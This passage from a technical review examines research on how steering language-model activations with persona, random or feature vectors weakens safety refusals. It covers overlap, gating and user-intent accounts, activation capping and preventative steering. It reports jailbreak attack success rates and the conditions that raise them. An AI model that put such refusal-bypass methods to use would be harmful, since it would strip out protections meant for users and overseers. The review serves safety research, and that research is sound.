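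Eight pushes towards conscientiousness would lower the refusal component by about 1.4 in total if later layers left them unchanged. The average harmful and harmless activations are 2.5 apart at layer 8 and 7.7 apart at layer 24, so the pushes would cover about half of the gap at layer 8 and a fifth at layer 24. That might be enough for requests that the model only just refuses, but it is a less convincing explanation for an ASR of 77.2%.

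Li and colleagues describe the geometry as a partial, Llama-specific account and say that traits combine non-linearly. In Qwen3.5-9B, all five traits had cosines of the same sign as in Llama, but steering towards high conscientiousness raised the ASR only from a baseline of 2.8% to 3.5%. The smaller effect in Qwen could come from a weaker relative push, so the result doesn't show whether the same geometry has different effects in the two models.

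Another result counts against simple overlap. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) measured the direction in which a roleplay prompt moved each model's activations. In both transformers tested, this direction had a cosine of 0.58 to 0.82 with refusal, so the roleplay moved activations towards refusal. Yet the roleplay had an ASR of 86.0% in Mistral-7B, one of the two transformers. In three models with other architectures, the cosine was mostly negative. Overlap could be part of the explanation in those three models and still fail for transformers, which nearly all persona research uses.

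### A gate between refusal and the answer

Zhong and Li propose that a persona acts after the model has computed a decision to refuse. In their June 2026 experiments, they added a "compliant" persona vector at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then tried to restore refusal, in some runs by removing the persona component at a later layer and in others by adding the refusal direction before or after the persona push.

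| Intervention | Refusal in Llama | Refusal in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona push at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Push, then persona component removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Push, then persona component removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Push, then a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |
| Refusal direction added at layer 14, then push | 2.6% | 23.0% |
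| Push, then refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |

Adding the refusal direction before the push did not restore refusal, but adding it afterwards did, partly in Llama and fully in Qwen. Removing the persona component also worked, whereas removing a random direction had no effect. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona "gates" refusal in the late layers, so the model computes a refusal but doesn't express it.

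Their main result comes from removing the persona component at layer 20, which restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%. This is weak evidence for a gate, because adding a vector and then deleting everything along it at the same layer cancels the push. Removal at layer 22 is a better test, and it shows that most of the push's effect still depended on the persona component two layers later. By layer 24, removal was much less effective, presumably because the intervening layers had already passed the effect on to other directions.

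The random control is also easier to pass than it looks, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the persona vector, so removing it leaves the push almost untouched. Removing any vector soon after adding it might restore refusal just as well, even if the vector is unrelated to personas. To rule this out, the researchers would need to suppress refusal with a different push, then remove that push along its own direction.

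The timing is also weaker evidence than the word "downstream" suggests. The push was added at layer 20, so it could only affect computation from that layer on. A persona set by a prompt is present from the first layer and might act much earlier. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 also disturbed the model itself, since Llama's answers then leaked almost no harmful information.

Zhong and Li reject overlap because the persona vector had a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Li and colleagues cite similar values in Llama as evidence of overlap. Neither reading follows from the cosine alone, because the effect also depends on the length of the push. A push of length 10 with a cosine of −0.18 still lowers the refusal component by 1.8.

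Another possibility is that the compliance vector is itself one of refusal's several directions, since the researchers built it by contrasting instructions to answer every question in full with instructions to withhold, deflect or refuse. If so, the experiment shows one part of refusal cancelling another, and a persona such as "conscientious" might work quite differently.

Some evidence does favour a gate. The same push left all 50 answers to harmless questions coherent, so it had not broken the model. The roleplay results of Chowdhury and colleagues also fit, since the distinction between harmful and harmless requests was still present at the request but faded at the first tokens of the answer. They could restore refusal by editing activations at those tokens, but the edits were not selective. One that reversed the scenario's effect also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage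 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

It is less clear whether models use a persona gate when nobody is steering them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) removed a persona direction from OLMo-3, which changed the model's decision on only one of 100 requests. Removing random directions changed none, and removing a direction tied to the model's moral judgements changed twelve. A push along a persona direction might therefore interfere with refusal even if ordinary refusal makes little use of that direction.

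Gating can explain why opposite pushes are both dangerous, but only in a broad form. If refusal belongs to the default assistant character, any large move away from that character, in any direction, could weaken refusal. Overlap can't explain this through the Assistant Axis, because Zhong and Li found slightly negative cosines between refusal and that axis (−0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen). Moving away from the assistant would, if anything, add a little refusal. However, the broad form of gating predicts almost the same results as plain damage to the model.

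### A changed view of the user

Refusal may also depend on who the model takes its user to be. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) made user-persona directions for Llama 2 13B, covering traits such as altruistic, selfish and law-abiding. They built the directions from yes-or-no questions about the user, such as whether the user looks for evidence to support their beliefs. Because the model refused every request in the standard AdvBench set, they had another model rewrite the requests to sound less obviously harmful.

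Without steering, Llama answered or showed willingness to answer 39% of the 100 rewritten requests. Subtracting the "selfish" vector at layer 13 raised this to 52%, while subtracting a vector for refusal itself raised it only to about 42%. Describing the user in the prompt was less effective, and "curious" was the only prosocial description that significantly increased the response rate. The differences are modest for 100 requests, and the people who checked the automated ratings agreed with one another only moderately (0.415, where 1 is perfect).

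To find out why steering worked, Ghandeharioun and colleagues copied activations from steered requests into a second prompt that asked the model to explain the motive behind the request. When they subtracted the selfish vector, the explanations became more charitable. For example, the model explained one request for misinformation by saying that the user wanted a "fictional study" as a thought experiment. The model was also more likely to call the user's motives "good" rather than "bad" when the researchers subtracted the vector than when they added it.

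This experiment doesn't rule out overlap either. The selfish vector had a cosine of 0.88 with the refusal vector, so subtracting one is close to subtracting the other. Part of that similarity comes from the format, since all vectors built from the answer "yes" resembled one another, whatever the question. But if overlap fully explained the effect, subtracting the refusal vector should have worked at least as well as subtracting the selfish one.

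*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026) sorted user personas by knowledge, intent, emotion and belief. Each category occupied a coherent space of a few dimensions, rather than all four sharing one general "user" direction. An activation's position along directions in these spaces predicted whether the model would refuse a given prompt, and steering along those directions changed the user profile the model inferred.

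Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested the effect on refusal directly. They had a model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. They then trained a small add-on to compress the model's activation into 128 numbers and write them into a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation. The add-on learned to make the second copy give the same answers about the user. The 128 numbers therefore carry the model's inferences about the user, and researchers can change them.

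In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting only the user's inferred intent from adversarial to benign lowered refusal of harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Random changes of the same size had much less effect, as did changing the user's inferred gender. An activation's position along the intent direction also predicted refusal with 88% accuracy across 390 prompts. Holmov and colleagues point out that refusal levelled off well above zero, so inferred intent is only one influence on it.

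These results are hard to interpret because a harmful request is itself strong evidence of bad intent. The training data included about 31,000 adversarial prompts, in which the request is often the main clue to who the user is. The apparent direction for user intent may therefore largely represent how harmful the request is. The directions for four supposedly different attributes, including user intent and trust in AI, also lay along almost the same line, with an average cosine of 0.91. Steering the model toward a benign user might then amount to steering it toward treating the request as harmless.

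The user account could explain why steering towards the conscientious cooperator weakens refusal. A system prompt assigns the trait to the assistant, but Li and colleagues added their vectors at every token, including the user's own words. Nothing in a vector for "kind and careful" ties those traits to the assistant. A model steered this way might treat the user as kind and careful, and so read a harmful request charitably. No one has tested this, and it has the same problem as the overlap account. A push towards carelessness and hostility should make the user look worse, yet the reckless antagonist had an ASR of 73.0%.

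### An experiment to separate the accounts

Most of the tools for a direct comparison already exist. Researchers could start with the cooperator push on Llama-3.1-8B, where the effect is large, and vary one thing at a time.

| Test | If overlap is the cause | If gating is the cause | If the view of the user is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every known refusal direction from the persona vector, then steer with the rest at its original length | Refusal largely returns | Refusal stays low | Refusal stays low |
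| Steer only the tokens of the user's request, or only those from the start of the answer | Either could work, depending on where the model reads its refusal signal | Steering the answer is enough | Steering the request is necessary |
| Keep the push, but reset the inferred intent of the user to its unsteered value | Little change | Little change | Refusal largely returns |

The first test should use the full set of refusal directions, because removing only one could leave a lot of overlap, as it did with Kocielnik and colleagues' risk-taking vectors. The set should exclude any direction built from instructions to comply or refuse, since removing that direction from a "compliant" vector would also remove the persona.

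Measurements during the push would help interpret the results. If gating is right, the model should still distinguish harmful from harmless requests at the request itself, as Chowdhury and colleagues found with roleplay prompts. If the user account is right, the model should infer more benign intent before refusal weakens when it is pushed toward the cooperator, but not when it is pushed toward the opposite persona, the reckless antagonist.

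More than one account could be correct. Overlap might determine which end of a trait is more dangerous, while something else causes the large rise at both ends. The calm authority and the volatile aggressor had almost the same ASR even though their vectors are exact opposites. None of the three accounts readily explains this, unless any large departure from the default character is enough to weaken refusal. Each test should therefore include random vectors of the same length, to show how much of the effect requires a persona at all.

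## Is it the persona, or would any push do the same?

When researchers steer a model towards conscientiousness and it refuses less often, the cause could be either the direction in which they moved its activations or the distance. To separate the two, they can repeat the experiment with random vectors, or vectors for unrelated concepts, of the same length and in the same layers. Both kinds of vector weaken refusal to some extent, so only the additional effect of a persona vector is evidence about personas.

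### What each control can rule out

Pushing along random vectors shows how much of the effect comes from the size of the push alone. Suppose a persona push gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%. If random pushes of the same length average 55%, the persona's direction adds about 5 points. If they average 5%, the direction adds about 55 points, though the persona it represents may not be the reason.

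Random vectors are a weak control. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular concept, whereas a difference of means points along a line on which real activations differ. Azizi and colleagues attributed some steering failures to sharply curved directions, which make up only about 0.4% of a random vector's squared length, compared with 1 to 5% for their differences of means. Later layers may therefore react more to a difference of means, whatever trait it was computed from, than to a random vector.

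A stricter control is a vector made the same way for something unrelated to safety. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) has an early example. Boosting a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for refusal lowered a model's benchmark scores, but so did boosting a feature for philosophy. The loss was therefore not specific to steering for safety.

### Random vectors and harmless features

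In *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues steered open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters in random directions. Their main test used 1,000 random vectors per model and 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard set covering ten kinds of harm. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. The researchers set the length of each push to a fraction of the average activation length at the model's middle layer, choosing a fraction that lowered MMLU scores only slightly.

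Llama-3.1-8B complied 4.6% of the time at a relative strength of 0.75, and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8% of the time at 0.5. The rate depended heavily on the kind of request. For Llama, it was 13% for fraud and deception, but 0.1% for sexual content and for economic harm.

Compliance also depended on steering strength. On a single request about making a bomb, Falcon3-7B's compliance peaked at 3% at a relative strength of 0.75, then fell as the text became incoherent. Llama-3.1-8B's reached 18% at a strength of 2. The larger Llama-3.1-70B was no safer, and random vectors at a strength tuned on one request made it comply about 25% of the time.

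The judge, Qwen3-8B, was instructed to count incoherent answers as safe, so gibberish should not have inflated these rates. When people checked 100 answers that it had marked harmful, they disagreed with it on only six.

Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 SAE features, and the overall rate was again 4.6%. A feature for Portuguese had its intended effect but also made the model answer a harmful request it had refused. The most effective feature, which concerned modal verbs, overcame refusal on 35 of the 100 requests. In a test on one request that used the same layer and strength for both, features raised compliance by 1 to 4 points more than random vectors. The full test added features at layer 19 and random vectors at layer 16, so the equal overall rates could hide a similar small advantage for features.

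Of the 1,000 features, 817 overcame refusal at least once. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a vector with an independent 4.6% chance of success on each request would succeed at least once in 100 requests about 99% of the time. The variation between features is more informative, since nearly a fifth never succeeded and one succeeded 35 times. A researcher who compares a persona vector with a single random vector could mistake this ordinary variation for an effect of the persona.

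### Overlap with refusal

Korznikov and colleagues argue that overlap with the refusal direction doesn't explain their results, because the 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 with that direction.

A rough calculation supports their claim about random vectors. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, a relative strength of 0.75 means a push about 7 units long. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any fixed direction, so the push changes the activation's component along the refusal direction by about 0.1. That is at most a few percent of the gap between the average harmful and harmless activations.

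However, the comparison used only one refusal direction at one layer. A push perpendicular to that direction could still affect refusal through another refusal direction or through later layers.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that overlap explains a great deal for a different kind of vector, made by contrastive activation addition (CAA). They made CAA vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, self-awareness and coordination with other AIs, and used them to steer Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. They tested the steered models on the JailbreakBench requests, both as written and inside two simple jailbreaks. Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the ASR by less than 15 points. The largest changes across all settings were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50.

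A vector's meaning was a poor predictor of its effect on the ASR. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised the ASR, as one might expect, but so did steering towards self-awareness. Steering towards coordination with other AIs or towards opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it.

Cosine similarity to the refusal direction predicted the effect of steering much better. In five of the six models, it accounted for 85 to 91% of the variation between vectors in how steering changed the ASR, but in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, it accounted for 2%. These figures cover only the jailbreak where the pattern was clearest and, judging by the published p-values, about nine vectors per model.

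Deleting the refusal component from a vector before adding it reduced the average change in ASR by only 15 to 25% in the five larger models. Overlap with the measured refusal direction therefore predicts harm well but directly causes only a small part of it. Vectors that oppose this direction may also oppose other refusal directions, and the deletion doesn't remove those components.

### When both signs weaken refusal

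The measure in these regressions also leaves out any effect that is the same in both directions. For each vector, Li, Fastowski and colleagues subtracted the ASR at a coefficient of −1.5 from the ASR at 1.5 and divided by 3. If a model has an ASR of 3% without steering, 40% when researchers add a vector and 34% when they subtract it, the measure is only 2 points per unit, even though both pushes raised the ASR by more than 30 points. Overlap could predict this measure perfectly without explaining why both pushes raised the ASR so much. The personality pushes on Llama-3.1-8B had this problem.

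Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, report results for both positive and negative steering. They used CAA vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, and tested them on plain requests and six jailbreaks. The table shows the average change in ASR across these seven settings, calculated from their published figures.

| Model | Unsteered ASR | Vectors added (1.5) | Vectors subtracted (−1.5) |
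|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | +14.2 points | −11.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | +25.6 points | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | +23.9 points | +9.0 points |

In the two Qwen models, one sign of the vector weakened refusal and the other strengthened it, as overlap predicts. In Llama-3.1-8B, both signs weakened refusal. None of the three vectors came from a Big Five trait, so pushing a model either way along a direction unrelated to those traits can weaken its refusals.

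These results only partly match the personality results, because subtracting the vectors made Llama less safe only under jailbreaks. On plain requests, subtracting them lowered the ASR by 0.3 points, whereas personality pushes in either direction raised it. The personality pushes may have been stronger, or they may have affected the model in a way that the three CAA vectors did not.

### Can the harmful part be removed?

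Li and Kasneci also tried to keep a steering vector's intended effect while removing its effect on safety. They looked for a direction r to delete from the vector, just as directional ablation deletes one from an activation. They then rescaled the corrected vector to its original length so the correction would not weaken the push.

Gradient descent adjusts r to make the model more likely to start its answers to harmful requests with refusal words, subject to two limits. On prompts about the intended behaviour, the model's output must stay close to what the original vector produced. On harmless requests, refusal must not become more likely than in the unsteered model. When r breaks a limit, the penalty for breaking it grows, which pushes r back towards meeting it.

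The next table gives the average ASR at a coefficient of 1.

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction deleted | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction deleted | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors' intended effect averaged between 88% and 113% of the original, depending on the model. They also protected refusal against three jailbreaks not used in the search. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate.

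The learned directions were similar but not identical across behaviours, with cosines of 0.24 to 0.84. Deleting their average from a new vector for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B reduced the rise in ASR from 10.6 points to 4.7. Deleting a direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought the ASR 5.5 points below the unsteered rate. Different vectors therefore seem to harm refusal partly through a shared component and partly through one specific to each vector.

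Li and Kasneci conclude that the loss of safety comes from a separable component of the vector. Their results show that the loss is avoidable, but not necessarily that the original vector contained a distinct harmful part. Deleting a direction that is at an angle to the vector can add a component the vector lacked. For example, deleting the direction r = (0.8, 0.6) from (2, 0) leaves (0.72, −0.96), whose second coordinate is no longer zero. The correction might therefore protect refusal partly through what it adds.

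Adding the corrected vectors to Qwen2.5-7B at a coefficient of 1.5 lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) by 9.5 points from the unsteered rate. Subtracting the same vectors lowered it by 20.0 points. Some pushes can therefore strengthen refusal in both directions, so not every sufficiently large push weakens it.

### Useful vectors with the same side effect

Developers could accidentally weaken refusal without steering toward a persona. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) made one vector to reduce refusals of harmless requests and another to make models answer in JSON, a structured data format. They tested both on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench.

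The compliance vector raised the attack success rate of Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%. That isn't very surprising, since the vector came from a contrast between refusing and complying. The JSON vector is a better control because its purpose had nothing to do with safety or character, yet it raised the attack success rate of Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5%. The push wasn't extreme along its own direction either, since it moved each activation only to the average level found in prompts that asked for JSON.

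Xiong and colleagues suggest that the vectors work by changing how an answer begins. Steering altered the next-token probabilities most at the first few tokens, where a safety-trained model would usually start to refuse. A model that opens with a curly bracket instead of "I cannot" tends to continue the way it started. A persona vector that changes the model's usual opening could weaken refusal in the same way, even if the persona is harmless.

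They also report that steering moved about 60% of harmful requests into the region of harmless ones. This is weaker evidence because they drew the boundary between the two regions on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, a method that distorts distances.

The side effects can be hard to see on plain requests. In a March 2026 paper, *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III steered four models of up to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife. They used five methods, each designed to keep the models refusing harmful requests.

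On plain harmful requests, steering changed the share of safe responses by between −10 and +5 points. With jailbreaks, the share fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering with a difference of means reduced the share under jailbreaks from 55% to 27%. One method used a direction perpendicular to the refusal direction, and the share under jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points, so avoiding overlap with one refusal direction was not enough to prevent the drop.

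A simple calculation shows how a push can weaken a model's defence with little effect on its responses to plain requests. Suppose the chance of compliance is 1/(1 + eˢ), where s is the model's margin in favour of refusing. If s = 4 for a plain request, the model complies 1.8% of the time, and a push that lowers s by 1 raises this to 4.7%, an increase of about 3 points. If a jailbreak has already reduced s to 0, the same push raises compliance from 50% to 73%, an increase of 23 points.

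Steering can also disturb behaviours other than refusal. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used 17 datasets to measure the side effects of five steering methods in three small models. They steered the models towards answering harmful requests, and away from hallucination and bias. The largest side effects were on moral and political judgements and on social behaviours such as sycophancy, while reasoning scores changed by less than 2%.

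A steering vector's intended effect is a poor predictor of its side effects. Steering Llama-3.1-8B away from contradicting the text in its prompt left it partly jailbroken and more biased, even with a conditional method meant to limit side effects. Steering against this kind of hallucination also moved political answers to the left in Gemma-2-2B but to the right in Llama.

### Do the studies conflict?

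The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Study | Models in the main tests | Size of the push | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Falcon3-7B | 0.5 to 0.75 of average activation length | Qwen3-8B; incoherent answers count as safe |
| Li, Fastowski and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 from 3B to 32B | Up to 1.5 times the original vector | GPT-4o-mini, with a separate label for incomprehensible answers |
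| Li and Kasneci | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and 14B | Up to 1.5 times the original vector | StrongREJECT |
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma 7B | Set separately for each vector | HarmBench classifier |
| Goyal and Daumé III | Llama 3B and 8B, Qwen 7B, Gemma 2B | Varies by method | Llama Guard 2 |

The findings on overlap with the refusal direction appear to conflict mostly because they concern different kinds of vector. The SAE features that Korznikov and colleagues examined had cosines close to 0 with the refusal direction, so overlap could explain little of the difference between them. The CAA vectors pointed with or against the refusal direction to varying degrees, and those degrees predicted the change in ASR.

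Li, Fastowski and colleagues concluded that larger Qwen models are more sensitive, because a given cosine was associated with a larger change in ASR in those models. This is harder to accept, because they multiplied each model's vectors by the same coefficients without adjusting for length. When learning their correction, Li and Kasneci used half the coefficient in Qwen2.5-14B that they used in the 7-billion version, because its activations at the chosen layer were larger. If the larger models' vectors were also longer, they could produce a steeper relationship even if all the models were equally sensitive.

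### How much of the effect belongs to the persona?

Llama-3.1-8B allows a rough comparison between personality vectors and random ones. By layer 16, the single-trait pushes in *Persona Non Grata* had a combined relative strength of at most about 0.85, close to the 0.75 of the random pushes in *The Rogue Scalpel*. The personality pushes had an average attack success rate of 52.8%, compared with 4.6% for the random ones. Taken at face value, these results imply that strength alone explains less than a tenth of the effect.

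Random pushes could account for a much larger share of the effect, because the judges differed. *Persona Non Grata* used Llama Guard, which gave a rate six times StrongREJECT's when Zhong and Li steered the same Llama model. If the 52.8% were corrected by the same factor, it would fall to about 9%, and random pushes would account for roughly half of the effect. The requests also differed, and the personality pushes covered eight layers instead of one.

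Direction clearly matters, though. The ten single-trait pushes had the same length at each layer, and the same judge scored them all, but their ASRs ranged from 8.7% to 81.0%. Their effects were also broader than those of random vectors. The conscientious cooperator raised the ASR in all eight subject areas, while a random vector or SAE feature that worked on one request usually failed on others.

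It is much less clear that a direction has to represent a persona to weaken refusal. Vectors for JSON, corrigibility and self-awareness also weakened it, and no comparison at matched strength shows that personality vectors weaken it more. Zhong and Li's random control does not test this, because they did not steer along a random direction.

A fair test on Llama-3.1-8B would compare Big Five vectors with random vectors and with many difference-of-means vectors for ordinary subjects, such as cooking and sport. All the vectors would need to have the same length and be applied at the same layers to the same requests, with a judge that separates harmful answers from incoherent ones. If the cooking vectors weakened refusal as much as the conscientiousness vector, the finding would be about Llama's fragile refusals rather than its personas. The present evidence leans that way. It supports an effect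 of a vector's direction beyond that of its length, but does not yet show that any of this effect is specific to personas.

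## Can steering hold a model in its safe character?

Steering a model toward its usual character might strengthen its refusals, since steering it away can weaken them. Lu and colleagues tested this with the same 1,100 persona jailbreaks they used when steering away from the assistant. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of these jailbreaks succeeded.

Steering towards the assistant end of the Assistant Axis significantly reduced the share of harmful responses. Counting only refusals would have missed most of this improvement, because refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. A steered model usually still answered the question but changed what it recommended. In one jailbreak, Llama was cast as an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. The unsteered model suggested vandalism and cyber attacks, while the steered one suggested boycotts and reports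 to regulators.

The drawback is that a fixed push moves every activation, even when the model is already behaving as the assistant. Anthropic's *Assistant axis*, a summary of the research for general readers, warns that constant steering could damage a model's capabilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when an activation has moved too far from the assistant end of the axis.

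### How activation capping works

Capping changes an activation h according to

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's projection onto it, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Despite the name, this version of the formula sets a floor.

Suppose τ = 5. If the projection is 2, then min(2 − 5, 0) = −3, so the formula subtracts −3v, which adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, then min(7 − 5, 0) = 0, and the activation doesn't change. With v = (1, 0), capping would change only the first coordinate, turning (2, 4) into (5, 4) and leaving (7, 4) as it was.

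Lu and colleagues had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. Each layer has its own axis and floor. These pushes don't accumulate across layers the way fixed pushes do, because capping at the next layer adds another push only if the projection has fallen below that layer's floor.

To set the floors, the researchers projected 912,000 responses onto the axis, including the model's default answers and its answers in other characters. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. The best layers were 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

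Lu and colleagues add that the default assistant's average response also lies near the 25th percentile. This is odd, because the assistant sits at one end of the axis and most of the 912,000 responses came from other characters, which should have lower projections. Perhaps they counted percentiles down from the assistant end. Either way, a floor near the assistant's own average is fairly high. Roughly half of the model's ordinary responses would fall below it, so capping probably makes small changes to many of them, although Anthropic describes it as a light touch that leaves most behaviour alone.

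### How well capping works

Lu and colleagues report that the best settings reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, but other accounts of the same experiment give a reduction of about half. According to *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the rate fell from 83% to 41% in Qwen and from 65% to 33% in Llama. Anthropic also reports a reduction of roughly 50%.

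With capping, at least a third of the jailbreaks still worked. Without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful responses at most 4.5% of the time, so capping removed about half of the jailbreaks' effect.

In Lu and colleagues' tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, the capped models did about as well as the originals. Some scores rose slightly. Qwen's mathematics score went from 81% to 83%, but with 1,000 problems a change of that size could be chance. A loss of a point or two would be just as hard to distinguish from chance.

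These results are somewhat optimistic because Lu and colleagues compared many combinations of layers and floors on the persona jailbreaks and the four capability tests, then reported the best combination's results on the same kinds of test. With 1,100 jailbreaks, a lucky choice of settings can't explain a drop of 30 or 40 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether settings tuned on persona jailbreaks would work as well against other attacks.

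The direction also mattered. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the largest principal component of their role vectors, which points in a similar direction to the Assistant Axis. In both models, capping along this component prevented fewer harmful responses than capping along the Assistant Axis. It also appeared to reduce capability more, but part of that drop came from the faster program they used to run the models for this comparison, which lowered scores by 2 to 3% on its own.

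None of the four capability tests measures fiction or role-play, where a user may want the model to leave its assistant character. The floor applies equally to harmless characters, such as a bard, and dangerous ones. Capping still allows some role-play. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation in which Qwen played an information broker, the capped model accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

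They replayed three other troubling conversations in the same way. The capped Qwen hedged on a simulated user's theories about its consciousness instead of endorsing them, and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another conversation, Qwen had promised to be an isolated user's only companion. With capping, it still offered support but suggested contact with other people. The capped Llama recognised signs of serious distress in the user who wanted to leave the world behind.

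The replays used the original user messages word for word, so the simulated user never reacted to the capped model's answers. They show that capping improved the replies at given points in a conversation, but not whether the conversation would have gone the same way if the earlier replies had been better. The researchers also used these conversations to check their chosen setting. They don't claim that the capped replies were the best way to respond to someone at risk.

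### Tests by other groups

No other group seems to have published a full replication of the capping experiment. Two have used parts of it, with less encouraging results.

*Social Priors* (2026) examines how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust and cooperation. In one test, the researchers applied capping to fine-tuned versions of Qwen 3 32B. The measured difference in expected money transfers was 1.766 without capping and 2.263 with it, so capping did not undo what the models had learned. The comparison is imperfect because capping also altered the measurements. The researchers also steered the original Qwen along the Assistant Axis and a range of role and trait directions, at three layers, and the amount of money it sent never changed by more than $0.42.

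Capping was designed for a different problem. A model can stay close to its assistant character and still hold a belief it picked up in fine-tuning, and there is no reason to expect a floor on the Assistant Axis to remove that belief.

The other test concerns drift in long coding sessions, where Ding and colleagues found that moving Qwen back along the axis did not make its replies more assistant-like. A short reminder in the text largely restored the assistant's usual manner, and it helped in all 23 models. Summarising the earlier conversation to save space, as coding agents routinely do, did not reliably have this effect. A reminder needs no access to activations, so any user of a hosted model could try it. But these tests measured tone and stated preferences, and a reminder might do little against a jailbreak written to override it.

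### Subtracting a trait or preventing it

Capping holds a model near its default character, which is of little use if fine-tuning has changed the default. Persona vectors can be used in two ways to deal with that. Developers can let the model learn the unwanted trait, then subtract the trait's vector every time the model runs. Or they can use preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

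Adding a trait's vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning can keep the model from learning the trait. Suppose the activations have a component of 1 along the hallucination direction, and fitting the training answers requires a component of 4. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the missing 3. If researchers add a vector of length 3 along that direction during training, the activations already reach 4, so training doesn't push the weights to change in that respect. When the researchers remove the vector, the component returns to 1. If they had added 5 instead, the weights would have had to shift the component by −2, and the finished model would show less of the trait than the original.

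Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two methods when teaching a model new facts. This training can make a model hallucinate more, because a true fact it has never seen looks much like an invented one, so the model may learn to state things it is unsure of instead of learning the facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 question-and-answer conversations, and steered at every layer.

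Before training, the model answered about 6% of questions on the new facts correctly, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93%. Chen and Arditi then increased the strength of each kind of steering until hallucination returned to its original level. At that strength, accuracy on the new facts was 37% with subtraction at run time and 79% with preventative steering. Subtraction also substantially lowered the model's MMLU score, while preventative steering largely preserved it.

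Both methods reduced hallucination to the same level, so a difference in strength alone doesn't explain the difference in accuracy. One possible reason is that subtracting the vector also makes the model less willing to state facts it has learned. Preventative steering also reduced accuracy, by 14 points on the material the model was supposed to learn.

Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on medical data that did not encourage any bad trait. It reduced sycophancy and hallucination from their ordinary levels to about zero and barely affected MMLU scores. They saw this as a sign that the method is unlikely to harm performance on clean data, at least as measured by MMLU.

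### A safety audit of preventative steering

MMLU doesn't measure refusal, which Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged either hallucination or sycophancy, added the matching persona vector at one layer during training, and varied its coefficient from 0 to 3. They then removed the vector and tested the models on harmful requests.

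The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench without preventative steering and with it at the highest coefficient. The last column shows the model's score for the unwanted trait at that coefficient.

| Training data | Model | ASR, coefficient 0 | ASR, coefficient 3 | Trait score, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
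| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

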